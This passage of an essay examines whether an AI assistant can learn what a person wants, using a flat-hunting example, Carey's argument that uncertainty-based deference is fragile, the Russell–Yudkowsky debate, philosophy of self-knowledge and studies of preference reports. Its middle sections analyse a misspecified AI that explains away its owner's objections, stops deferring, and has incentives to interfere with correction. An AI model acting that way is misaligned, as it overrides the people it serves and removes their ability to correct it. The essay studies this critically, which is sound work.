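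The assistant might also rule out a particular bias by changing what Ana sees and watching how she responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) adapts techniques for tampering with a learner's rewards into tools for diagnosing a user's hidden biases. But the general result still applies, because Ana's policy already includes what she would do in every such experiment.

Looking inside a person's head would reveal more about her preferences, but not everything. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if he has exactly the two cards that give him four tens, and he has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better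 hand. If her thoughts were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to be confident that the part labelled as estimating the cards really did that, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

A capable AI could probably learn which assumptions people make. People constantly judge each other irrational and often agree about it, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. An assistant that had read much of what people have written would know that most of them trust a night-time visit to show how noisy a flat is, and it would have no reason to take seriously the idea that Ana always picks the flat she hates. But an AI could know what people count as a mistake without using their judgement as its standard. Designers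 have to build or train the AI to use that standard, because observation alone won't make it do so.

People also share only some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how someone assesses her own values. These disagreements probably matter most when Ana would want to correct the assistant, since it should get the easy cases right without her.

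### An AI that is sure and wrong

An AI can also go wrong when the possibilities it considers do not include the truth. Researchers call such a model misspecified. If Ana's assistant considers only which flat she wants to buy, and not whether she wants to buy one, it will take her "no" to the third-floor flat as evidence that she wants the first-floor one.

Carey uses a small numerical example to show why learning doesn't fix this. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to its owner, and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. The risky action gains her 2 or loses her 50. The one robot in ten with the sign error mentioned earlier calculates the payoff as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it would choose the risky action even if it learned the exact value of $\theta$.

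The faulty robot also explains away its owner's advice. Carey's robots assume that their owner recommends the best action more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. Since the faulty robot thinks the risky action is best whatever $\theta$ is, it can only treat a recommendation of the safe action as one of her rare mistakes. The robot's error and $\theta = 1$ coincide in one game in twenty, and she then loses 50, which averages 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2 in any other game, so she loses on average.

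Uncertainty about what the owner wants is not enough to prevent this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats such uncertainty as necessary for keeping a robot under an imperfectly rational person's supervision. Carey's robot is uncertain about $\theta$, but it is certain about the sign, where the mistake is.

With people, the problem is more likely to be that the AI has a mistaken theory of their biases. In a comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, someone who advised on the essay imagines an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you beg it for chocolate, it concludes that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

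Ana's assistant could do the same. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that she wants the flat, and believes that nervous buyers like her refuse 90 per cent of the flats they want and 95 per cent of those they don't. Her "no" then lowers its confidence only to 98.9 per cent. If it treats each refusal as separate evidence, ten of them lower it to about 98.3 per cent. If it had instead believed that she was wrong one time in ten, as in the earlier calculations, three refusals would have lowered it to 12 per cent. If she really does dread living near her office, the assistant's theory about nervous buyers leaves it almost unable to learn this from her refusals.

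A clever AI would sometimes notice that something was wrong. If the assistant expected Ana to accept nine flats in ten and she refused nine in a row, it would have seen something it had given a one-in-a-billion chance, and a good reasoner would then suspect that it had overlooked a possibility. But the theory about nervous buyers predicts refusals. Under that theory, even if Ana wants every flat she sees, there is about a 35 per cent chance that she refuses ten in a row, so the refusals would not surprise the assistant.

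The same problem affects a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot follows a person's orders for a while and then checks how well its model predicted them. Carey objects that a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction for the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how bad these could be, because a model can have Ana's preferences backwards and still predict her perfectly, so it would pass the robot's check.

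So when an AI stops deferring on these grounds, its decision is evidence that it is confident, but little evidence that it knows what the person wants. An assistant that has learned Ana's preferences and one that has explained away all her objections will both buy, and both will be able to say why she refused.

### Whether deference would still be needed

Russell replies to Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* that an AI should never be certain of something false about what people want. He points out that the AI in the paperclip example could reach such false certainty only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero.

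Other defenders of designs based on uncertainty have extended this into a general reply that fully updated deference is a weak objection. They argue that if the truth is among the possibilities the AI considers, and its probabilities are sound, it will refuse to shut down only when it expects people to be better off, by their own standards, if it carries on. It will be right on average, so shutting it down would be a mistake. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its starting assumptions or its code, and such errors can spoil almost any design. These defenders admit they are more worried that developers under competitive pressure will select AIs for getting things done ahead of having accurate beliefs.

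Some people accept that a well-informed AI might rightly stop deferring. The commenter with the ice cream example allows that losing deference is "perhaps" fine if the AI has learned your preferences perfectly. A contributor to *Is CIRL a promising agenda* just wants an AI that does good things and not bad things, and doesn't consider continued deference essential. Even Yudkowsky agrees that a perfect rule for learning human values would produce an AI that serves them. He objects that people wanted the off switch in case the rule was imperfect, and uncertainty doesn't give them a switch that works in that case.

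The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how wrong an AI's final picture of people would be. Russell thinks small errors are tolerable, because if the AI's version of human preferences differs from the real one by 0.1 per cent, and people get 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they will probably still have far more than they would achieve by themselves. Yudkowsky expects the final picture to be so far off that acting on it would destroy everything people value. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that Russell can't infer a small error about what people want from a small error in predicting what they do. The theorem doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, though, since an AI that had learned from many human judgements would be unlikely to settle on a reversed set of preferences.

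People who could no longer correct an AI would also lose the usual way of finding such errors. Engineers test a design, work out what went wrong and fix it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that an AI that isn't corrigible generally has incentives to interfere with this process. One participant in the discussion under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* thinks that nobody could remove every error from a model of a person without completely simulating her mind, and would rather build systems that stay uncertain about the model itself. That seems the better plan for Ana's assistant, because if it were unsure whether its theory about nervous buyers was true, it would learn something from her tenth refusal.

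The argument therefore depends most on the premises that evidence can reveal what Ana wants and that the possibilities the AI considers include the truth. Both premises depend on the AI having a correct account of how her wants lead to what she says and does. If it has one and keeps it up to date as she changes, her corrections may well dwindle to nothing because it already knows everything she wants. Without such an account, her corrections may dwindle just as fast while the AI is still ignorant of some of what she wants. A more capable AI is more likely to gather the evidence available to it, but some of the evidence about Ana may be available only to her.

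## What people can know about their desires that an observer cannot

Only Ana felt the dread that came over her in the kitchen. If her assistant can never find out about reactions like that one on its own, she could keep giving it new information by correcting it, however capable it becomes. Whether it can depends on how people know what they want, and philosophers disagree about that.

### A method of one's own

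In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne imagines an office worker, Jim, who believes that he wants a cup of tea and that his colleague Pam wants a coffee. Pam normally has coffee at this time and is heading for the kitchen, so Jim has decent evidence about her. But she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit. Jim could also be wrong about wanting tea, but that is much less likely, and he will back up his claim by drinking the tea and visibly enjoying it. His access to his own desire is therefore privileged. It is also peculiar, because he can find out that he wants tea while sitting at his desk, but he has to watch Pam or ask her to find out what she wants.

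People can have peculiar access to their mental states (their own way of knowing them) without privileged access (knowing them better than others do). In Byrne's example, someone may have her own way of telling that she is anxious and still be no better at it than her friends are. The idea that other people can know our moods better than we do is close to ordinary wisdom. How well people know their desires depends on the desire. If Jim says he wants tea, he is probably right, but his colleagues might reasonably doubt him if he said he wanted to run the company or stay single for ever.

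Jim has only glanced at Pam, so we can learn little from his mistake about how accurate an observer with six years of her messages would be. If Ana's assistant became more accurate than she is about everything she wants, she would no longer have privileged access to her desires, though she would still have peculiar access to them.

Her reactions might still be useful to the assistant at that point, just as her refusals could be informative when she was wrong more often than the assistant was. But a person can have her own way of finding something out without adding to what others know. For example, a parent can test a baby's bath with an elbow, but this adds nothing once someone has read the thermometer.

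Most philosophers in this debate write about wanting, which differs from preferring. Byrne describes someone who would be delighted to eat at either of two restaurants, and so wants both, but prefers the Indian one. Ana could be certain that she wants each of two flats and have no idea which she wants more. If anything, accounts of how people know what they want make knowledge of preferences look easier than it is.

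### Ana as a detector

On one traditional view, Ana finds out what she wants by looking inward, where nobody else can look. Acquaintance theorists, who follow Bertrand Russell, think she is directly aware of some mental states. She doesn't have to infer her dread from anything else, as she would infer last night's rain from wet pavement. This view is most plausible for sensations because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think a sensation just is the way it seems to the person who has it. If they are right, no instrument could improve on Ana's awareness of how the kitchen feels to her, provided she pays attention.

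Ana can have that feeling without knowing what she wants in a flat. William James objected that direct contact with a mental state isn't enough for knowledge, because one also has to classify the state correctly. Ana might mistake alarm at the price for dread of the office. A desire also involves dispositions to act. Wanting lemonade, for example, partly means being disposed to go to the fridge if one thinks there is some in there. The assistant may have better evidence than Ana about how she would act in situations she isn't in, such as whether she would turn down every flat near her office.

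Inner-sense theorists compare self-knowledge with perception. David Armstrong proposed that people have a self-scanning process, which takes their mental states as input and produces beliefs about them. A scanner like that could pick up desires as well as sensations, and would give Ana a signal that the assistant lacks. But Armstrong allowed that one person's scanner could in principle monitor another person's mind, so a machine's could too. On this theory, peculiar access is a method that nobody else can use yet. (Anyone building such a machine would at first have to check its readings against what people said about themselves.)

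Byrne doubts that people detect their own mental states with an inner scanner. Such a scanner could break while the rest of the mind kept working, and a person would then have to infer from her scratching that she probably had an itch, but nobody seems to be in that condition.

Ana's corrections will stay informative indefinitely only if her signal is unpredictable as well as private. Even if she had a scanner that only she could ever use, she could still report what it detects, as when she says "my heart sank when I saw how close the office was". The assistant can record each reading she reports, and after enough of them it may be able to predict the next one.

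### Ana as an interpreter

Gilbert Ryle's 1949 book *The Concept of Mind* introduced the phrase "privileged access" in order to attack the idea. Ryle thought that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, but somewhat better, mainly because they are always there to observe their own behaviour. They can also overhear their own silent monologues, which he thought required no special faculty. The assistant has, in a sense, been present for much of Ana's life, and it forgets less of it than she does. If Ryle is right, her only advantage is that she knows what she has said to herself in silence.

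*Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor 2009) describes how a person can use her own thoughts and feelings to work out what she wants. Katherine is standing by her sleeping son's crib when the words "have another" come into her head. She doesn't know whether this is a desire or a passing thought. Over the next weeks she notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and that she feels something like envy when she learns an acquaintance is pregnant. She tries saying to herself "I think I want another child" and waits to see whether it continues to seem true. She may then notice that every child she imagines is just like her son, and decide that she really wants to have him all over again.

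Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine is looking for the desire that best explains her thoughts and images. Two signs suggest that she has found it. The desire makes sense of what she keeps imagining, and once she accepts it, she stops wondering whether she wants a child and starts imagining how to manage having one. The signs aren't conclusive, because some people can't bear not knowing and cling to the first answer they think of.

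On this account, Ana has to explain why she keeps picturing herself in that kitchen at seven in the morning with her work phone ringing. She concludes that she dreads living near the office. The assistant might point out that she imagined similar scenes in the week before she signed for each of her last two flats, both of which she loved, and conclude that she is afraid of signing things. It needs her to describe what she imagines, but it may then interpret those scenes better than she can. She may not interpret them well herself, since people in experiments by Nisbett and Wilson misidentified what had influenced their choices.

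She will probably control the supply of evidence for longer. Many of the images are fleeting, and people interpret them almost without noticing, so she can't report them all. She can also produce new ones on purpose, by imagining the flat in February or with a lodger in the second bedroom. The assistant can suggest what to imagine, but unless it can already predict the result, it has to wait for her to describe it.

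Byrne thinks people infer their desires from facts about the world. When a companion asks where he wants to eat, he thinks about the food, the décor and the trip across town, not about himself. He proposes the rule that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it. This would be a bad rule for finding out what other people want. Walking to work tomorrow may be desirable for Pam because of a traffic jam she hasn't heard about, but she still wants to drive. The rule works for one's own desires because people tend to want what they believe is desirable.

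The rule has exceptions. In a state of listlessness that philosophers call accidie, someone lies on the sofa, knows that a bike ride in the sun would cheer him up, and doesn't want to go. According to Byrne, he can tell that he doesn't want to go because the bicycle is ready, there is nothing good about staying on the sofa, and he is still there. An observer such as the assistant could reason in the same way. If Ana were on the sofa, it could see as well as she could that she wasn't riding the bicycle. It would have to consider what she finds desirable instead of what is desirable, so it would depend on its knowledge of her opinions, but that knowledge can improve.

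### Ana as the author of her desires

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) argues that people ordinarily know what they want by making up their minds, rather than by discovering it. When someone asks Ana whether she wants the lighter flat, she considers whether it is worth wanting. If she decides that it is, she thereby comes to want it and knows that she does. She could also learn of a desire from a therapist or from the assistant's records, but unless she could endorse it, she would relate to it as if it were someone else's.

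McGeer's *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* retells a thought experiment of Moran's in which a woman observes everything in her own mind, completely and without error, but her thinking has no effect on what she finds there. She is related to her own mind as a telepath would be to somebody else's. That would be normal for the telepath, but something is badly wrong with the woman, because she has no say in what she believes or wants. Moran concludes that people's authority over their minds doesn't consist in accuracy. It may rest instead on the thought, about any given person, that "it is his business what he thinks about something".

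Even an assistant that could read Ana's mind perfectly could not make up her mind for her. Her authority to do that doesn't depend on observation, so better observation can't take it away, and having it doesn't show that she observes herself any better than the assistant does.

Moran's account works best for belief. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you consider the weather, and your conclusion is your belief. The account also suits intention, since deciding to go to the cinema normally means you intend to go. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, argues that desires follow our conclusions less reliably. A person can decide that cycling to work would be better than driving, all things considered, and still want to drive. Moran concedes that someone can be drawn to an activity because it is disgusting and still recognise the desire as his own. So Ana can't reliably find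 out which flat she wants by working out which is better.

She could ask which is more attractive to her. But Webber points out that to answer, she must already know some of her desires, such as how much she minds noise. If she had learned those by observing herself, then anyone with the same observations could do the same calculation, and making up her mind would not give her a way of knowing that others lacked. Lawlor similarly objects that Moran replaces the question of what one wants with the question of what to want. Katherine might discover that she does want a second child and still decide against having one.

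### How the flat strikes her

Webber identifies the missing knowledge using Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that people mostly experience their desires in how things look and sound to them, rather than as inner forces. An alarm clock seems to demand that they get up, and a glass of water looks inviting when they are thirsty. Ana can find out what she wants by turning her attention from the kitchen to how the kitchen seems to her. She can also think about a prospect, such as a four-minute commute, and notice whether it appeals. Only she is directly aware of how things seem to her. Others have to infer it from her behaviour or ask her, and asking works only because she already has access to the answer.

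This makes Ana a source of information, although an assistant that could infer accurately enough how things seemed to her wouldn't need to ask. Webber discusses an episode from Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason* that suggests how hard this inference can be. Daniel wants to prove that he isn't sentimental, so he sets out to drown his cats in the Seine, but at the water's edge he finds that he can't. He had interpreted his past behaviour in a way that gave no hint of how much he wanted to go on caring for them.

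An observer with the same records could have made the same mistake, and Daniel found out only when he was there with the cats. Ana's January list went wrong in a similar way. If some desires become apparent only in the situation, neither she nor the assistant can look them up beforehand. The assistant could still guess, perhaps from how similar people had reacted in similar kitchens, but both would learn her reaction only when she had it.

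Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, also holds that people know their desires through their responses to things they imagine. The claim covers only desires connected with enjoyment, but these include desires about where to live. In the paper's example, Issa is hungry and can't tell what for. Her roommate Rudy tells her it is ice cream, because whenever she asks this question, ice cream makes her happy and she regrets eating anything else. She goes to the freezer because of this evidence. She may now know that she wants ice cream, but the thought of it doesn't move her, and Marcus describes her as acting on Rudy's advice about what will please her. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream, and she knows what she wants simply by wanting it, because her desire consists in taking pleasure in the thought of eating some.

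An assistant that understood Ana better than she understood herself would be in Rudy's position. It might correctly tell her that she wanted the flat, and she might believe it without feeling any wish to move in.

However, this account also makes it fairly easy for Rudy to be the more accurate of the two. The pleasure someone takes in imagining a thing may not match the pleasure of having it. A man might try to marry a film star and realise only later that he had wanted to marry the girl next door all along. Marcus thinks the man was wrong about what he wanted, and that such mistakes are common and can be explained without repression. In this sense, what people really want depends on what would please them. Rudy's record of past bowls of ice cream is good evidence of that, and so are the assistant's records of buyers like Ana.

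It seems at least as natural to say that the man did want to marry the film star and was wrong only about whether he would enjoy it. On that description, Ana has good access to what she wants now, though the assistant may still be better at forecasting how she will feel once she has it.

### Authority as a rule of conversation

Other philosophers explain Ana's authority by how people treat what she says. Expressivists compare "I want to leave" with a wince. They think the remark comes directly from the desire, without Ana first judging her own mind or consulting evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most radical expressivists hold that such remarks are neither true nor false. Most present-day expressivists think the remarks can express knowledge, but some are much less interested in how they do so than in why listeners presume they are true.

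McGeer traces the presumption to the commitment people make when they say what they want. If Ana says she wants the lighter flat and then spends the weekend bookmarking quiet ones, she owes people an explanation or a retraction. She may need help to live up to what she said. McGeer compares such people to a novice pilot who knows she should trust her instruments over her sense of balance, and relies on a warning buzzer or a co-pilot to make sure she does. Ana might similarly ask the assistant to stop showing her quiet flats. Moran would see this as something she inflicts on herself, because her reasoning alone hasn't settled her desire. McGeer sees it as an ordinary part of being responsible for one's own mind.

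None of this gives Ana better evidence than the assistant has. Her remarks could still be informative even if they expressed no knowledge, just as a vet learns a lot from a dog's whimper without supposing that the dog has views about its own mind. In that case, the assistant would be learning from Ana's reaction rather than from her opinion of it, and it might learn as much from her face or pulse.

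The presumption also makes it harder for an assistant to explain away everything Ana says, whether or not she is well informed. McGeer holds that overruling someone's word about her own mind requires strong evidence from the rest of her behaviour and a reasonable account of how she went wrong in the particular case. The assistant's theory that nervous buyers refuse flats they want would not meet this standard, since it explains every refusal in the same way.

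### Knowledge of a different kind

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that Google would know people better than their partners do, and perhaps better than they know themselves. Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, accepts that algorithms can outperform people's self-knowledge but denies that they can have a better version of it. On this view, people understand themselves by making sense of their experience from within, and doing so partly makes them who they are. An algorithm can record what someone did, and perhaps what she saw, but not what these things meant to her.

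The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that he realised at 21 that he was gay, and that an algorithm tracking his eyes on a beach might have inferred it when he was 14. Razinsky replies that the algorithm would have detected something earlier, but not what Harari came to know. Whatever he went through in coming to understand himself as gay, whether resistance or relief, was part of what being gay was for him, and no inference from eye movements could replace it.

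This may well be right, but it doesn't follow that the algorithm is missing information. Only Ana can come to terms with disliking her job, but a friend can know that she has done so. Some of what Razinsky describes is information in the ordinary sense. If the kitchen reminds Ana of the one where her parents used to argue, the assistant needs to know this to understand her refusal. It won't find this in her bank statements, but she can tell it. The argument is mainly against systems that work from clicks, eye movements and other traces instead of what people would say about themselves. An assistant that Ana talks to can use what she says. Her words won't give it her experience, but they may be enough to stop it proposing flats with that sort of kitchen.

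Razinsky also argues that people's failures to know themselves are part of who they are, so a complete and unbiased picture of someone would misrepresent them. A man who has outbursts of rage and hardly acknowledges them is partly defined by that denial. This is a good objection to a model that records only the rage. But his friends can know about both the rage and the denial, and so could an AI, which would then know more about him than he does.

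Razinsky acknowledges that someone might consider the dimension that algorithms miss unimportant. It matters for predicting which flat Ana prefers only if it would change the answer. If it would, the assistant needs some sign of it in her words or behaviour, and the argument gives no reason to think such signs are always missing.

### If Ana told the assistant everything

Suppose Ana wears a sensor for a year and describes to the assistant every reaction and daydream she can. If she is a detector, or an interpreter of the kind Lawlor describes, the assistant should learn less and less from her corrections. She starts the year with a signal that the assistant lacks. By the end, the assistant has much of that signal and can predict some of the rest, so she can add only what she learns from images too fleeting to report and from places unlike any she has been in before.

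If Ryle is right, the year should make little difference, because the assistant could already learn most of what she wants by watching her. If her daydreams greatly improved its predictions, that would be evidence that Ryle underestimated how much people keep to themselves.

Moran and McGeer can accept either result. At the end of the year, Ana would still have to make up her own mind and live up to what she says, even if the assistant could predict her decision a day earlier. That may give the assistant a reason to stop when she says no, but one that doesn't depend on learning anything from her refusal.

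## How accurately people report their own preferences

If Ana spent a year telling the assistant about her reactions, it would learn only as much as her descriptions got right. Psychologists have tested descriptions like these since the 1970s, but they have set people quite different tasks. Ana can say which of two flats she wants, explain why she wants it, or state a general rule for her choices, as she did in her January list. She might be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, just as most native English speakers can hear that "a wooden old table" sounds wrong but few can state the rule it breaks. This is partly why the experiments don't support the conclusion people sometimes draw from them, that nobody really knows what they want.

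Experimenters have to check different kinds of preference reports in different ways. If a person states a general rule about what she prefers, they can test whether it predicts her next choices. If she gives a reason for a choice, they have to vary the supposed cause and see whether the choice changes. A plain "I want this one" is the hardest to check. It usually agrees with what she picks, but both could be mistaken, and there is seldom anything better to compare it with.

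### Saying why

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by which pair was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

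In another experiment, students memorised a list of word pairs and then named a detergent. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in these situations don't observe the causes of their responses, but rely on a theory about what usually makes someone like a pair of stockings, such as the knit. A stranger can apply the same theory, and outside observers' guesses often matched people's own explanations. If Ana explains her refusals this way, she has no special authority about why she turned the flat down.

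The stockings experiment gives much less reason to doubt people's reports of what they want than their explanations of why they want it. The passers-by did favour the pair on the right at that moment, but they were wrong about the cause. In the same paper, Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson further narrowed the 1977 argument to responses that come from unconscious processes. He wrote that people have to infer the causes of those responses, but have privileged access to the causes of responses that come from conscious thought. Suppose Ana stands in the kitchen thinking that her manager will expect her to come in on Sundays, and refuses the flat because of that thought. She can then report her reason correctly. If the smell of fresh paint made her uneasy without her noticing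 it, she will probably blame something else, such as the commute. She may be unable to tell which of these happened.

### Failing to notice a swap

An experiment published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005 seems to cast doubt even on whether people know which option they want. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers included people who later said they had suspected something.

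The other participants explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the choice-swapping experiment with text written by AI. Fifty people compared pairs of responses, as paid raters do when developers train a model on human feedback. For four of each person's choices, the experimenters presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Thirty-nine people missed all four swaps, so at least 156 of the 200 went unnoticed. People's explanations of choices they hadn't made were about as long as their explanations of real choices and took about as much time to write. A developer who collected these explanations would have had no easy way to spot the false ones.

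Participants who missed the swap may still have had a preference to begin with. In *Aligning to Illusions*, some of them gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally picked, so they had retained something of their first choice. Many of the alternatives may also have been close, and someone who only slightly prefers one face to another has little reason to check which photograph she is holding. Ana would surely notice if the assistant swapped the third-floor flat for a very different home, such as a houseboat.

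Choice blindness is a stronger reason not to infer from Ana's silence that she got what she wanted. If the assistant tells her "this is the light one you liked" when she had preferred another flat, she may agree and even explain what she likes about it. Objections are probably more reliable, because nothing in these experiments would have pushed people to deny a choice they had really made.

### Writing instructions for an AI

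Stating a general rule is harder than giving a reason, because the rule has to cover cases the person hasn't seen yet. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how well people can write such a rule for an AI that will act for them. In the study, 267 American adults each made 13 choices between lotteries, with the average payout and other statistics on the screen. They each wrote a prompt describing how an AI should choose for them, with their earlier choices still in view. They then made 13 new choices of a similar kind.

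Ellis and Huang gave the 13 original choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, and the prompt to another copy. Each copy then predicted the new choices. People had reason to take the prompt seriously, because one of these AIs' decisions might determine their bonus. The researchers excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their prompts, in case they hadn't written it themselves.

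An AI given a person's earlier choices predicted 74 per cent of their new ones, and an AI given the person's self-description predicted 71 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable but small. An AI that knew nothing about the person predicted 65 per cent, so the self-description improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points and the earlier choices by about 9.

Two choices were enough to equal a prompt if they came from harder questions, such as those where the average payouts were close and no simple shortcut gave the answer. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, raised the AI's accuracy only from 65 to 68 per cent. Almost everyone makes the same easy choices, so they reveal little about any one person.

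The weakness was mainly in what people wrote. When Claude described each person based on their first 13 choices, a second copy of Claude that read only this description predicted 73 per cent of the person's new choices, about as many as the AI that saw the choices themselves. A written description can therefore contain the necessary information, but people had trouble writing one that did. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. They also used words such as "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". A more capable reader might learn more from a short prompt, but it can only guess at details the writer left out.

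Not every AI writes good descriptions either. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its predictions from descriptions it wrote were only 71 per cent accurate, no better than those from people's own prompts. Its accuracy rose to 74 per cent when it used Claude's descriptions.

People whose choices followed a simple pattern lost little by writing a prompt. Economists' standard theory of choice under risk, expected utility, multiplies the value of each prize by its probability. Suppose someone prefers a certain prize $M$ to a four-in-five chance of a larger prize $H$. If winning nothing is worth zero, she must also prefer a one-in-four chance of $M$ to a one-in-five chance of $H$, because the second comparison is just the first with both sides divided by four:

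$$u(M) > \tfrac{4}{5}\,u(H) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \tfrac{1}{4}\,u(M) > \tfrac{1}{5}\,u(H)$$

Many people nevertheless take the certain prize in the first case and the long shot on $H$ in the second. The economist Maurice Allais made violations of this kind famous. Ellis and Huang tested each person for four of them. Among people who showed none, the AI with the prompt was about as accurate as the AI with the choices. Each additional violation lowered the first AI's accuracy by about 4.1 points and the second's by about 2.6.

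Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complicated and harder to put into words. Someone who follows expected utility has to explain only how much she values different sums of money, while someone who treats certainty as special has to explain that too, and may never have noticed it. Ana could be in the same position if she minds noise much more on a street where she knows nobody. Her instruction to find "a quiet street" would then be honest but incomplete.

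People were also poor judges of how well they had explained themselves. Each participant chose whether the AI given her choices or the AI given her prompt should represent her. Among those for whom one AI did better, 56 per cent picked it, which is not reliably more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most chose the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. So if Ana is sure that her January list describes her well, the assistant should not treat her confidence as strong evidence that it does.

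Results varied from person to person. The AI with the choices did better for 46 per cent of people, the AI with the prompt did better for 28 per cent, and they tied for the rest. An assistant that ignored everyone's instructions and went by their behaviour would therefore serve more than a quarter of people worse. Ellis and Huang also gave models both the prompt and the choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 per cent. Ana's list asks for quiet but her past rentals were all on loud streets, so which flat she is offered might depend on which company made her assistant.

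This experiment can show only so much about preferences, because Ellis and Huang scored the AIs by how well they predicted what people chose next. That method favours past choices, since any bias or carelessness in the first 13 choices probably affected the next 13 too. If someone wrote "go for the best average payout" but was then swayed by a big prize, her choice lowered her prompt's score, even if the prompt was closer to her considered preference. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preference may be unclear when what she says differs from what she does.

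### Ranking what matters

Settings pages and questionnaires often ask for something simpler than a prompt, such as a ranking of what matters most. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such a ranking fits people's choices. Fifty people who handle email at work imagined being a project manager at a large technology company. From each of 15 pairs of imaginary emails, they chose the one they would rather have an AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

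Across the 16 emails, effort best predicted how strongly people wanted help, with a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation for urgency was close to zero, but when people ranked the four factors afterwards, they ranked urgency first on average.

Lai and colleagues then turned the rankings into a rule that gave urgency 40 per cent of the weight, effort 30, the sender 20 and routine 10. They compared it with a rule that weighted all four factors equally and with one based on people's choices, which gave urgency no weight and effort more than half.

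| Method of predicting | Share of 750 choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner answer | 55.2% |
| Weights based on people's rankings | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 58.9% |
| Best machine-learning model | 60.5% |
| Weights based on people's choices | 61.3% |

The rule based on rankings correctly predicted about 9 fewer of the 750 choices than equal weights did, but about 19 more than always guessing the more common answer. Lai and colleagues' statement that it did worse than "naive baselines" is therefore true of only one of the two in the table. The rule based on rankings also predicted about 27 fewer than the rule based on choices, but this comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had worked out the latter rule's weights from the same 750 choices they used to test it. They tested the machine-learning model on choices it had not been trained on, and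 it beat the rule based on rankings by about 21.

The claim that people got their priorities backwards is also stronger than the evidence supports. The average ranks for urgency and effort were nearly tied, at 2.06 and 2.18, but the rule turned them into weights of 40 and 30 per cent. The ranking form listed urgency first and effort second, so some people may simply have ranked the factors in the order they appeared. The form also asked how much each factor mattered to whether an email was "worth drafting". Some people may have read this as asking which emails deserve a reply, in which case urgency is a sensible answer.

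Still, people's accounts seem to have changed when they looked back. Straight after each choice, they mentioned urgency in about 20 per cent of their explanations. At the end, 66 per cent of people named it as something they had considered. Part of the increase must come from the final answers being longer, covering nearly three themes on average instead of one. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. Both explanations are plausible, but a study of 50 people role-playing can't show how common such changes are.

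### What people's priorities do track

A rule may also look wrong because the researcher measured the wrong thing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show how much this matters, using a public dataset that other researchers collected in late 2023. In it, 1,396 people first rated how important seven qualities were to them in an AI's responses, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then had up to seven conversations each, and at the start of each conversation they rated the answers that up to four different models gave to the same message.

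Chen and colleagues first measured the seven qualities by analysing the text. For example, they scored factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, and safety by counting cautionary phrases. By these measures, people's stated priorities were almost unrelated to their ratings. People who said they cared more about factual answers did not reliably give higher ratings to answers with more numbers and capitalised words.

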